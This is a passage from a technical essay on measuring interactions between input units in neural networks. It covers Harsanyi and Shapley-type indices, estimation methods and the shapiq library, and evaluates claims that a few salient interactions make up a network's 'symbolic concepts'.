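When the analyst leaves background words in place, the interaction she measures for a group S is the sum of S's own interaction and those of all larger groups that S forms with background words. In the earlier example, "never" had an interaction of −1, "fails" one of −1.5 and the pair one of 4.5. If she selects "fails" and leaves "never" in the background, she measures −1.5 + 4.5 = 3 for "fails", which makes the word look strongly positive. This value is correct for this sentence, in which "never" is present, but it doesn't show that the positive effect comes from the pair. An advantage of leaving background words in place is that a text with 20 or more of its words intact looks much more like ordinary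 writing than one with nearly everything masked.

The choice of words also affects which interactions can be found. Ren, Gao and colleagues used words that someone had marked as meaningful and left out those on a standard list of very common words. That list includes "no" and "not", so the experiment cannot detect negations with these words, which are among the clearest examples of interactions in language.

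They also suggest selecting the units with the largest Shapley values, but this can miss units whose interactions cancel. A word with an interaction of −1 by itself and +2 with one other word has a Shapley value of −1 + 2/2 = 0, so the analyst would drop it.

For images and three-dimensional objects, researchers often combine small units into larger ones. In the motorbike models of Ren, Gao and colleagues, nine labelled parts take the place of 2,500 points, which leaves only 512 groups. If an analyst merges units i and j into a block, the block's interaction with a group T of other units is

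I(T ∪ {i}) + I(T ∪ {j}) + I(T ∪ {i, j}).

If the analyst treats "never" and "fails" as one block, the measured effect is −1 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 2, which does not show the joint effect of 4.5 separately. Someone also has to decide where each part begins and ends. If a network recognises a motorbike by the place where the seat meets the frame, no single part matches the feature it uses.

An analyst can also start with large units and refine them later. Kang and colleagues describe earlier methods for language models that first score paragraphs and then look at sentences or words. Two rounds with ten units each take only about 2,000 runs, but an analyst who ranks paragraphs individually in the first round can discard one that matters only in combination with another.

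### What a cap on order saves

Instead of reducing n, the analyst can consider only groups of up to k units. The number of such groups, including the empty one, is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k):

| Largest group | 20 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 166,751 | 167 million |
| 4 | 6,196 | 4.1 million | 42 billion |
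| 5 | 21,700 | 79 million | 8.3 trillion |
| no limit | 1.05 million | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^301 |

(Butler and colleagues speak of 100^5, or ten billion, interactions of order five among 100 units. This counts the same group many times in different orders.)

For Harsanyi interactions, capping group size reduces model runs as well as storage, because a group's interaction depends only on masked samples that keep no units outside the group. At 10 milliseconds per run, evaluating all groups of up to two among 100 units takes 51 seconds, groups of up to three take 28 minutes, and groups of up to five take nine days. With a cap of k, doubling the number of units multiplies the work by about 2^k. Without a cap, doubling the units squares the number of groups.

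A cap on group size does not by itself reduce the number of runs needed for the Shapley interaction index or Faith-Shap. It shortens the list of values, but each value is still an average or a best fit over masked samples of every size, so computing even one exactly takes all 2^n runs unless the analyst knows something about the function. Shapley-Taylor is a partial exception, because only its values for groups of exactly k units depend on larger sets.

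If no interaction really has more than two units, 5,051 scores determine all 2^100 scores of an input with 100 units. In practice this is fragile. The score of the complete input would be

v(N) = Σ_{i<j} v({i, j}) − 98 · Σ_i v({i}) + 4,851 · v(∅).

An error of only 0.01 in the score of the completely masked input would shift the prediction by almost 49. Many tiny three-way interactions could make it just as inaccurate, because there are 161,700 groups of three. Samples with almost everything masked are therefore a poor basis for predicting the network's output on a nearly complete text, which is one reason to use samples of all sizes.

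### Where the effects above the cap go

The interactions above the cap remain in the scores, and each index deals with them differently. Suppose that the score is 1 if all five units of an input are present and 0 otherwise, and that the analyst sets the cap at two. All ten pairs then have a Harsanyi interaction of zero. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 0.1. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.2 and each single unit −0.2. Adding up the values of the groups that are still present gives these predictions:

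| Units kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harsanyi interactions up to order 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

The shortened list of Harsanyi interactions gives the correct output for every sample except the complete input, which is the one the analyst wants to explain. The other two indices give the correct output for the complete input, but only by assigning effects to pairs that have none. A reader who sees ten equal pairs cannot tell whether the network uses ten pairs or one group of five.

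She can check whether the list is missing something by comparing the predictions with the network's scores on new masked samples. Kang and colleagues do this with 10,000 random samples per input. A low R squared means the list leaves out a lot, but a high one doesn't guarantee that every group on it is real. They also tested Faith-Banzhaf, a variant of Faith-Shap that gives all masked samples equal weight, on film reviews. Raising the cap on group size let it predict the scores about as well as their own method, but the computation it needed grew quickly.

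### Fitting capped interactions by regression

Tsai and colleagues define Faith-Shap as the solution of a weighted regression, so a natural way to estimate it is to run the regression on a sample of the 2^n scores. Each masked input gives one equation, in which its score should equal the sum of the values of the groups it contains. The open-source Python library *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) includes this method.

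Ordinary regression needs at least as many masked samples as there are groups, which means 5,051 for groups of up to two among 100 units. The lasso can work with fewer if most of the true values are near zero, but it still needs a column for every candidate group. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, the time for ordinary regression grows in proportion to m · n^(2k), where m is the number of masked samples, n is the number of units, and k is the largest group size. Doubling n with the same m therefore multiplies the time by 16 for groups of up to two and by 64 for groups of up to three. Memory is also a constraint, since with 100 units and groups of up to three, the equations contain a matrix with 166,751 rows and columns, which takes up about 220 gigabytes.

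Regression works well where it is feasible. The same paper compared several estimators on 54 datasets and measured the squared error of the estimated interactions relative to their true size. A plain regression on the presence of groups was competitive with the best method and sometimes beat it.

Existing methods can estimate interactions between pairs in inputs with far more than 20 units, the approximate limit that Kang and colleagues give. Researchers have used regression to estimate interactions between image patches and words in CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, with 60 to 72 units per example. An input with 72 units has only 2,629 groups of up to two. The figure of 20 better describes the test collections than the methods, because checking an estimate requires the exact answer. Muschalik and colleagues computed all scores in advance only for inputs with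 up to 16 units, which take up to 65,536 runs each. The comparison on 54 datasets used exhaustive runs only up to 25 units. For larger inputs, its true values came from models with a known structure, such as trees.

### Estimating by random sampling

SHAP-IQ, a method from 2023, replaces the regression with a weighted average. Every index in this family is a sum over all masked samples, Σ_T w_S(T) · v(T), in which the weights w_S(T) are known in advance. The analyst draws m random sets T_1, …, T_m, where set T has the probability P(T), and estimates the index of S as

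(1/m) · Σ_j v(T_j) · w_S(T_j) / P(T_j).

Dividing by the probability corrects for drawing some sets more often than others, so the estimate is right on average. Each run contributes to the estimate for every group. The older method of sampling random orders uses runs less efficiently. An order of 100 units gives the joint effects of only the 99 adjacent pairs, so it takes about 50 orders and 10,000 runs to measure each of the 4,950 pairs once on average.

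The weakness of SHAP-IQ is its noise. If the sets are equally likely to have any size, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proves that the variance for a Shapley interaction of k units, with k at least 2, is at most proportional to

M² · n^(k−1) / m,

where M is the largest absolute score. With 100 units and 10,000 runs, and ignoring constant factors, the typical error could be a tenth of M for pairs and as large as M for groups of three. The estimate for a group of three would then be worthless. These are upper bounds, but the paper also reports matching lower bounds.

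The experiments agree with the theorem. On 32 tabular datasets, adding a SHAP-IQ estimate to correct the remaining error in another method's results made the values of pairs more accurate as the number of runs grew, but helped less for inputs with more units. For larger groups, the correction made the results worse on medium-sized inputs, even with many runs. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends the correction for inputs with fewer than 30 units, or if m is much larger than n^(k−1).

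Part of the noise comes from the size of the scores. Suppose every score includes a constant 5. The constant has no effect on any interaction, but SHAP-IQ multiplies it by positive and negative weights that cancel only on average. SVARM-IQ, published in 2024, reduces this problem by sorting the sampled sets into classes by their size and by which members of S they contain. It averages the scores within each class and combines the averages using their exact weights. Once each class has at least one sample, the constant cancels exactly because it is the same in every class.

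Both methods work for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. For Faith-Shap, Muschalik and colleagues list them as estimating values only for groups of exactly k units, where k is the cap, so an analyst who caps group size at two gets values for pairs but not for single words.

Butler and colleagues left SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ out of their comparison on texts of 256 to 512 words because, they said, both methods enumerate every possible interaction. That is a good reason to exclude them for groups of four or five words, but not for pairs, since 512 words form only about 131,000 pairs, which a computer can easily store. For pairs, accuracy is the more serious obstacle, because the number of model runs needed to reach a given error grows with the number of words.

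### Testing pairs directly and using gradients

Archipelago, a 2020 method by Michael Tsang and colleagues, measures each pair's joint effect in only two contexts, one with all other units masked and one with all of them in place. It then squares the two effects and averages the squares. With 100 units, this takes 10,102 runs, or under two minutes at 10 milliseconds each. The method has no sampling error, so any mistakes come from ignoring contexts where only some of the other units are masked.

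Squaring prevents effects of opposite sign from cancelling. In the majority vote among three units, Archipelago therefore gives each pair a value of 1, where the Shapley interaction index gives 0. The method then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups, which avoids a search through all groups of three or more. Merging can make a group too large. If units 1 and 2 interact and so do 2 and 3, all three end up in one group, even if the three have no joint effect. Archipelago can also miss effects that appear only in half-masked inputs. If the score is 1 only when three particular units are present and two others are absent, it finds the pair that must be absent but none of the three units that must be present.

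Integrated Hessians, by Joseph Janizek and colleagues, uses second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of slightly changing one unit depends on the value of another. The method averages these derivatives along a path from the baseline values to the actual input. At each point on the path, one extra gradient calculation per unit gives the derivatives for all of that unit's pairs, so the number of calculations grows with n rather than n².

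This is fast, but it requires access to the network's internals and covers only pairs. Many networks use the function max(0, x), whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at one point, so the analyst has to replace it with a smooth approximation and ends up explaining a slightly different network. The inputs along the path are also partly faded rather than masked, and a network's response to a half-faded word may be a poor guide to its response when the word is absent.

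### The shapiq library in 2025 and 2026

Most of the sampling and regression methods are available in the shapiq library. Its introductory example explains a house price prediction from eight columns with a budget of 256 model runs. Eight columns have 2^8 = 256 subsets, so the budget covers all of them and the result is exact.

The changelog for *shapiq* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, goes up to version 1.8.0, dated 20 October 2026. Version 1.4.0, from October 2025, added ProxySPEX, and version 1.5.0, from May 2026, added ProxySHAP. Both estimate interactions by fitting a simpler model to the scores. Version 1.5.0 also changed the general explainers to return only Shapley values by default, instead of values for units and pairs. The four estimators added since then return only Shapley values, which are for single units. OddSHAP and ShaplEIG came in July, LeverageSHAP in August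 and PolySHAP in October.

PolySHAP can also cap group size, but it uses the interactions to make the single-unit Shapley values more accurate and doesn't show them to the user. It fits a regression that includes interactions up to a chosen order, or only those on a list the analyst supplies, and then calculates the Shapley values from the result.

According to the changelog, the default budget counts masked samples, not evaluations of the model. With marginal sampling, the library fills each masked sample with values from up to 100 other rows of data, so 2,000 masked samples can require 200,000 evaluations. The changelog also lists a fix in version 1.8.0 for OddSHAP, which had failed on inputs of more than 1,030 units. At about that length, the number of ways to choose half of the units exceeds the largest number a computer can store in its standard format, so the library now calculates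 with logarithms.

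## Why a trained network may need only a few interactions

A list of 2^n interactions is of little use unless most of them are close to zero. Ren, Li and colleagues checked whether this holds in small trained networks for short texts, images and tables. They computed every Harsanyi interaction for single inputs and sorted the results by size. Usually, a few interactions were large and the rest were negligible. For most of these networks, 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the scores on all masked samples.

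To choose the short list, they began with all 2^n interactions and removed them one at a time, always taking the one whose removal added least to the total squared error on the masked samples. They kept the values of the remaining interactions unchanged, because a refitted number would no longer be a Harsanyi interaction. To measure success, they used the ratio

R = Σ |I(S)| / ( Σ |I(S)| + |Δ| ),

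where the sums run over the interactions on the list, and Δ is the score of the complete input minus the sum of those interactions. This is a lenient test. If the list omits an interaction of +3 and another of −3, they cancel in the complete input and Δ is zero, but the prediction is off by 3 for any masked sample that contains only one of the two groups.

Ren, Gao and colleagues found the same steep decline in more networks, including several image classifiers and two networks for 3D objects, using 50 to 500 inputs per dataset. On handwritten digits, enlarging the image patches from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels made no clear difference. In a paper for the 2024 ICLR conference on machine learning, they then tried to prove that a trained network should have few salient interactions.

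### Three conditions on the scores

The proof works with average scores. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of exactly m units. It measures how much the score rises, on average, when m units are restored. Ren, Gao and colleagues assume that:

1. No group of more than M units has an interaction, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average ū(m) never falls as m increases.
3. For any m′ up to m, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant.

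They defend the first condition on the grounds that an AND of 100 units would disappear if any one of them were masked, which they regard as a sign of overfitting. The second reflects their expectation that a classifier becomes more confident as it sees more of the input. The third limits how quickly that confidence can fall as units are masked. If p is 1, half of the units give at least half of the full rise in score, but if p is 10, they may give as little as a thousandth of it.

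The link to interactions is a counting argument. A random set of m units contains a particular group of k units with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). If A(k) is the sum of all interactions of order k, then

ū(m) = Σ_k [ C(m, k) / C(n, k) ] · A(k).

An example in their appendix has five inputs, all equal to 1, and the function x_2 + x_3 + x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3 + x_1 x_2 x_3, which ignores the last two inputs. With baselines of 0, the sums are A(1) = 2, A(2) = 2 and A(3) = 1, and the formula gives these averages:

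| Units kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

(The appendix has 1.8 for three units because one of the ten scores is wrong.)

The averages also determine the sums. From left to right, the average score rises by 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.8. These steps grow by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and that growth increases by 0.1 each time. The first numbers in these three sequences, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, are the average interactions of a single unit, a pair and a group of three. If the averages lay on a straight line, the interactions of every order above one would average zero. A network whose average score rises smoothly therefore has small average interactions at high orders, although large positive and negative interactions could still cancel out.

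### From the averages to a bound on the count

Setting m′ = 1 in the third condition gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1), and the second condition gives ū(m) ≥ 0. Every average therefore lies between 0 and n^p · ū(1). The first condition leaves only M unknown sums, A(1) to A(M), which the averages determine. Ren, Gao and colleagues write each sum as

A(k) = (λ_k · n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n) · ū(1),

with λ_k between −1 and 1. This form is no restriction by itself, because any number can be written in powers of n. The restriction comes from an upper limit on δ.

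To get from the sums to a count, they define η_k as A(k) divided by the total absolute size of the interactions of order k. It is 1 or −1 if all of these interactions have the same sign, and close to zero if they nearly cancel. Each salient interaction contributes at least the threshold τ to the total size, so the number R_k of salient interactions of order k satisfies

R_k ≤ |A(k)| / (τ · |η_k|).

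If δ is small and η_k is not close to zero, this bound grows roughly like n^p. The number of groups of order k grows like n^k, and the total number of groups grows like 2^n, so only a small share of groups could be salient in a long input.

Halving the threshold τ doubles the bound. The bound also weakens when positive and negative interactions cancel. If half of the pairs have an interaction of +1 and the other half −1, then A(2) and η_2 are both zero and the averages put no limit on the number of salient pairs. Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that near-cancellation makes the bound much higher, but say it remains far below the number of groups unless η_k is exponentially small.

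Cancellation between different orders is a more serious problem because it affects δ. The upper limit on δ depends on a weighted sum of the λ_k, and when that sum is close to zero, δ can be large. Consider ten units and a score that is 1 if at least one of the first nine is present and 0 otherwise. No interaction contains the tenth unit, so the first condition holds with M = 9, the value that Ren, Gao and colleagues use in their experiment. The average score is 0.9 with one unit present and 1 with two or more, which satisfies the second condition, and the third with p = 0.16. Yet every non-empty group of the first nine units has an interaction of +1 or −1, so 511 of the 1,024 groups have salient interactions.

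In this example, the sums for orders one to nine are 9, −36, 84, −126, 126, −84, 36, −9 and 1. The average score of the complete input gives only their total, which is 1. The three conditions therefore don't guarantee few interactions unless a further requirement limits cancellation. Ren, Gao and colleagues list ORs of many units as an exception and say that these ORs violate the first condition, but this is true only if M is smaller than the number of units in the OR.

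### One thousand sentences with ten words each

Ren, Gao and colleagues used 1,000 SQuAD texts to test whether real networks meet the conditions, treating ten words in each text as units. They tested three language models from 2022 and 2023, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, which are very small compared with current systems. They counted an interaction as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest one in the same text.

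| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that met the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Average p | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Salient interactions, second condition met | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Salient interactions, second condition not met | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The values of p were mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. When p is 1.18, keeping half of the ten words preserves on average at least 44% of the rise in score. The texts that broke the second condition had more salient interactions, as the theory suggests, but still few compared with the 1,024 possible. These low counts help an analyst, but something other than the proof must explain them, because the proof assumes the condition that these texts broke.

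The number of salient interactions varied widely between texts. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, larger than the average of 29, so some texts must have had far more salient interactions than the typical one. Ren, Gao and colleagues also discarded texts for which the model predicted a very common word, such as "the", or for which restoring all ten words raised the score by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. The results therefore describe texts where the chosen words clearly mattered.

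In all three models the counts were well below the bound, but they could not have exceeded it. By the definition of η_k, |A(k)|/|η_k| is the total absolute size of the interactions of order k, so the bound is the total absolute size of all interactions divided by the threshold. Any list of numbers, from a trained network or a random generator, contains at most that many entries above the threshold. Computing the bound also requires every interaction, so an analyst can't use it to predict sparsity in advance. The bound does show how large the interactions are in total. With a threshold of 5% of the largest interaction, an average bound of 198 means that their absolute sizes add up to about ten times the largest one.

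The second and third conditions are easier to check. Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest running the network on a few random masked samples of each size, which takes a number of runs proportional to n instead of 2^n. This check doesn't measure cancellation, so a network that passes can still have many interactions.

It is also hard to tell from experiments with ten words how fast the number of salient interactions grows. A count of about 30 would fit both n^1.5 and 1.4^n, but for 1,000 words the first gives about 32,000 interactions and the second about 10^146. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates the bound as proportional to n^ξ/τ, with measured values of ξ between 1.9 and 2.2. If those values held for 1,000 words, n^ξ would be between 500,000 and 4 million, which is a tiny share of the 2^1000 possible groups but still too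 many for a person to read.

### Parity, periodic functions and noise

Some simple functions have many interactions. Suppose the score is +1 if the number of units kept is odd and −1 if it is even. Every group then has an interaction of size 2^|S|, positive if the group has an odd number of units and negative otherwise. With ten units, the largest interaction is 1,024, so a threshold of 5% leaves only the 386 groups of six or more units as salient. The other 638 interactions are excluded because they are small relative to the largest one, even though each is at least as large in magnitude as the score.

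Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a three-layer network to decide whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The network classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. They conclude, correctly, that such tasks do not meet the conditions. They also conclude that parity has no inference patterns, which is harder to accept because parity is a short, exact rule. It looks complicated only when written as a sum of ANDs, and needs just one term when written as a sum of parity functions (the Fourier form).

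Periodic functions cause a similar problem. Suppose the score is the sine of the sum of all inputs, each input is π/2 and the baselines are 0. Keeping 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 inputs then gives scores of 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. The interaction is 1 for each single input, −2 for each pair, 2 for each group of three, 0 for each group of four and −4 for each group of five.

Noise can produce many interactions even if the underlying function has none, because I(S) accumulates the errors of 2^|S| scores. Suppose the largest true interaction is 2, so the threshold is 0.1, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error of typically 0.01. With ten units, noise alone would push about 140 groups over the threshold, almost all of them with five or more units.

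### Separating ANDs from ORs

An OR needs many interactions because Harsanyi interactions can only express ANDs. If a and b are 1 for units that are present and 0 for masked ones, then

a OR b = a + b − ab.

An OR of three units takes seven terms, and an OR of m units takes 2^m − 1. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the sky if any of several patches is blue. With ten patches, this one simple rule becomes 1,023 interactions.

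A method from their group therefore uses two kinds of interaction. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, describe it in detail. It divides every score into two parts and an error:

v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S) + ε_S.

The Harsanyi formula, applied to v_and, gives the AND interactions. The OR interactions come from

I_or(S) = − Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v_or(N∖T),

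where N∖T is the set of all units outside T. This is the same calculation with the roles of kept and masked units exchanged. An OR interaction contributes to the score of a masked sample if at least one member of its group is present.

For example, suppose a film review's score drops by 2 if the review contains "boring", "disappointing" or both. Describing this with AND interactions takes three terms, −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, whose absolute values sum to 6. A single OR interaction of −2 between the two words describes the same effect.

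Nobody knows the right division of the scores beforehand, so the method searches for one that keeps the description short. It sets v_and(S) to half of the score plus an adjustable number γ_S, and v_or(S) to the other half minus γ_S. It chooses the γ_S values that minimise the sum of the absolute values of all AND and OR interactions. At the same time, it adjusts the errors ε_S within a narrow range, at most 2% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅) in Chen and colleagues' version and 4% in that of Ren, Gao and colleagues. This can remove small irregularities that would otherwise appear as many high-order interactions.

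Both changes make the explanation less certain. Harsanyi interactions are the only numbers that satisfy the bookkeeping rule for ANDs, so an analyst with fixed baselines has no choices to make. With two kinds of interaction, ten units have about 2,000 interactions to describe 1,024 scores, and every choice of γ_S reproduces the scores equally well. The only basis for choosing among them is the preference for a small total size, and sometimes there is a tie. Suppose word a alone scores 1, word b alone scores −1, and both together score 1. In one description, a adds 1, b subtracts 1, and the two jointly add 1. In another, a adds 2, and the presence of either word subtracts 1. Both descriptions, and any mixture of the two, fit the scores perfectly and have a total size of 3.

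Chen and colleagues saw this ambiguity in practice when they ran the fit twice on the same sentence and BERT model, changing only the starting values of γ_S. The 100 largest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21%. Both solutions were short and had similar totals, so an analyst who ran the method once would have no reason to suspect that another run would produce a mostly different list.

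The error terms are small for each score but can have a large effect on interactions. The interaction for a group of five units combines 32 scores, so changing each score by 4% of the total rise in score can change the interaction by up to 128% of that rise. No single choice of errors could do this for every group at once, but one can still remove a substantial high-order interaction. Ren, Gao and colleagues applied this noise removal before counting salient interactions in the SQuAD texts, using AND interactions only. Their counts of 29 to 51 therefore partly reflect a procedure that optimizes for sparsity.

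A deterministic network returns the same score each time it receives the same masked sample. Apart from rounding errors, its small deviations from a short list of ANDs and ORs are therefore part of what it computes, and calling them noise assumes they are not. An analyst can reasonably leave them out of a summary, as long as the summary reports how closely the remaining interactions predict the original scores.

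### Do the same interactions recur?

Ren, Gao and colleagues describe salient interactions as the "symbolic concepts" that a network uses. Finding the same interactions in different inputs supports this claim better than finding a short list of interactions for one input. They cite earlier work from their group that found a significant overlap between inputs of the same category. In five motorbike models they picture, the interaction between the light and the front wheel ranged from 1.72 to 1.96, and the one between the front wheel, middle frame and back frame ranged from −0.84 to −1.23. These stable values suggest that the network responds similarly to these parts across motorbikes.

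They also argue on theoretical grounds that if each input had its own set of salient interactions, the network would have to encode an enormous number of patterns. This makes recurrence plausible but doesn't prove it, because the three conditions apply to one input at a time and don't limit how many different interactions a network can use across all inputs.

Comparisons between networks are less encouraging, because networks trained on the same data can differ considerably in their interactions. Ren, Li and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks on the same tables, with different random starting weights. For each group of input features, they took the smaller and the larger of the two networks' interaction sizes, then divided the sum of the smaller sizes by the sum of the larger ones. Identical networks would score 1, but these pairs scored 0.25 to 0.38. If both networks have the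 same total interaction size, a score of 0.25 means that 40% of that total overlaps.

After adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small harmful changes to its inputs, the overlap for the same kind of network was 0.47 to 0.63. Adversarially trained networks also needed fewer interactions for the same ratio R. The overlap thus depends on how a network was trained, which we would expect if the interactions describe something real about the network. If they do, the interactions in an ordinary network reflect its random starting weights as well as the task.

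Chen and colleagues, from the same research group, accept that sparsity and exact matching do not make interactions faithful to the network. They propose explaining several networks at once and preferring interactions that all of them share. For each group of units, their main penalty counts only the largest interaction among the networks, so once one network has a strong interaction in a group, the others can have one there with little increase in the total penalty. A smaller penalty on all interactions limits the number of redundant terms.

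The experiments covered three pairs of networks: two sizes of BERT that judged film reviews, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicting the next word, and two image classifiers that recognised the digit 3. The networks in each pair shared more of their strongest interactions when they were explained together than when each was explained separately, though the lists of interactions became slightly less sparse. Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones.

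The greater overlap is hard to interpret because the method rewards it directly. The method also makes the networks share most of their division into ANDs and ORs, which removes one source of disagreement without showing that the networks compute the same thing. Fitting a trained network together with an untrained one would be a useful control because it would show how much overlap the method can produce by itself.

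### How interactions change during training

If interactions reflect what a network has learned, they should change meaningfully during training. Ren, Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions in image classifiers, BERT models and a network for three-dimensional objects. Before training, most of the total interaction strength was in medium-sized groups, perhaps partly because there are more of them. Ten units, for example, form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one.

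In the first phase, training removed most medium- and high-order interactions and strengthened low-order ones. In the second phase, interactions among larger groups of features gradually gained strength. As this phase began, the gap between the network's error on training data and on new data widened, a common sign of overfitting. Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that high-order interactions carry over to new data less well, which fits this account.

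One explanation of the second phase treats training as fitting the network's final interactions while random noise gradually fades. The noise for a group S has variance 2^|S| · σ², so it is 32 times as large for a group of six units as for a single unit. When σ² is large, the best fit suppresses interactions among large groups, and these return as σ² falls. The predicted interaction strengths for different group sizes matched the measured ones well at several stages of training.

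The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ren, Zhang and colleagues used the interactions of the fully trained network as the target and chose σ² at each stage to get the closest match. The theory therefore had to predict only how interaction strength spreads over the orders during training. It doesn't predict which groups the network will learn, which is what matters for deciding whether a group is a concept.

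### Concepts or a summary of masked behaviour

The dispute is partly about what "concept" means. Ren, Gao and colleagues set aside the question of human concepts and ask only whether a short list of ANDs can accurately account for the network's scores on all masked samples. If so, the network has symbolic concepts by their definition. In ordinary use, though, the claim also suggests that a process inside the network detects "light and front wheel" and adds its effect to the score.

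Interactions can't establish this stronger claim because they depend only on the scores. Two networks with the same masked scores have identical interactions, even if one works through many layers and the other looks up the answer in a table. Ren, Zhang and colleagues note that a non-zero interaction doesn't require any neuron to represent the AND. They also criticise explanations that replace a network with a simpler model, arguing that matching outputs don't guarantee matching reasoning. Their list of ANDs and ORs is such a model, so the objection applies to it too.

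Whether the list is short also depends on the choice of baselines and logical building blocks. Baselines learned to reduce interactions will leave fewer of them. A network that computes parity follows one simple rule but has a full set of Harsanyi interactions. An OR of ten units has 1,023 interactions if the building blocks are ANDs, but only one if ORs are allowed. The number of salient interactions therefore measures how well these choices suit the network's behaviour, and other choices could give a different list of "concepts".

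The evidence better supports the weaker reading, that interactions compress a network's behaviour under masking. Many networks with about ten units have a few dozen large interactions and many small ones. The changes during training and the recurrence across motorbikes suggest that these interactions capture real regularities. But starting the fit from different values gives a mostly different list of interactions, so the fit has not identified the network's building blocks. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to find the internal signals that correspond to an interaction, alter them, and check that the score changes as the interaction predicts.

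Other critics object more generally to explaining networks after they are trained. Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations can do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Ghassemi and colleagues, who described failures of existing methods in healthcare and called their use for medical decisions a false hope. The theory of interactions is partly an answer to these critics, but matching the network's outputs exactly on masked samples doesn't remove the danger they describe. A doctor could still mistake a pattern in the network's scores on partly masked scans for the reason behind a diagnosis.

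One research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, led by Quanshi Zhang, produced the proof, the experiments on sparsity and the claim about concepts, so independent tests on longer inputs would be especially valuable. Kang and colleagues, who work elsewhere, also assume in their 2025 method SPEX that only a few groups of input features matter, but they describe the scores with Fourier coefficients, which makes parity one of the easiest cases for their method.

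## Finding the few interactions with designed masks

An analyst who expects only a few large interactions doesn't have to test the candidate groups one by one. Each run of the network produces a score that combines the effects of all groups whose units are still in place, so a single score carries information about a huge number of groups. If the masked samples are well chosen, a computer can use the scores to identify the few groups with large interactions.

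### Pooled tests for groups of units

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) introduced the sparse Möbius transform, which searches for large Harsanyi interactions, also called Möbius coefficients. The idea comes from group testing, which Dorfman described in 1943 as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from many soldiers and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, so if the disease is rare, the laboratory needs far fewer tests than there are soldiers.

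Masking a set of units can serve as a pooled test. Suppose that only one group of units has an interaction. Its effect disappears if the analyst masks any member and stays if she masks none, so the group's members correspond to the soldiers with syphilis. If the group is a single unit out of six, three tests are enough to find it. The first masks units 1 to 4, the second masks units 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third masks units 1, 3 and 5. Each unit produces a different pattern of results. For a group of up to t units among n, a good design takes about t log n tests.

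When several groups have interactions, their effects mix, so the analyst forms b overlapping pools of units and switches the pools on and off in all 2^b combinations, masking every unit that belongs to a pool that is off. She then applies the Harsanyi formula to the pools as if they were units. This gives one number, called a bin, for each set of pools. Each bin equals the sum of the interactions of all groups that have units in all of those pools and in no others.

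If there are many more bins than salient groups, most of these groups have a bin to themselves. To find out which group is in a bin, the analyst repeats the runs with an extra set of units masked throughout. If the bin contains only one group, its value stays the same when no member of the group is in the extra set and drops to zero otherwise. Any other value means the bin contains several groups. After identifying a group, the analyst subtracts its value from the bins it falls into under other choices of pools, a step called peeling. This often leaves another group alone in its bin.

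Kang and colleagues illustrate the procedure on "Her acting never fails to impress", keeping only the four largest interactions. It takes 56 runs instead of 64, but the reduction is much larger for long inputs. If K groups of at most t units have interactions in an input of n units, the number of runs grows in proportion to K t log n. Without a limit on group size, it grows in proportion to K n. In a simulation with 1,000 units and 100 interactions, the transform recovered all the interactions exactly from roughly 100,000 of the 10^301 possible masked samples.

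The proofs assume that the K groups are independent random picks from all groups of at most t units, and that every other interaction is exactly zero. Such picks nearly always have the maximum size. For example, 97% of all groups of up to three among 100 units have three members. Real interactions fit these assumptions less well, since "never" and "fails" have effects both alone and together. The 2024 paper acknowledges such overlaps and suggests that a more specialised algorithm could exploit them.

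Noise is a bigger problem. The paper proves that a version of the transform withstands noise, but the proof assumes noise of fixed strength in each bin. Errors in the scores, however, accumulate in the bins, as they do in Harsanyi interactions. The many small interactions that the analyst treats as zero also act as noise. Kang and colleagues write in *SPEX*, published a year later, that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

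### Parities in place of ANDs

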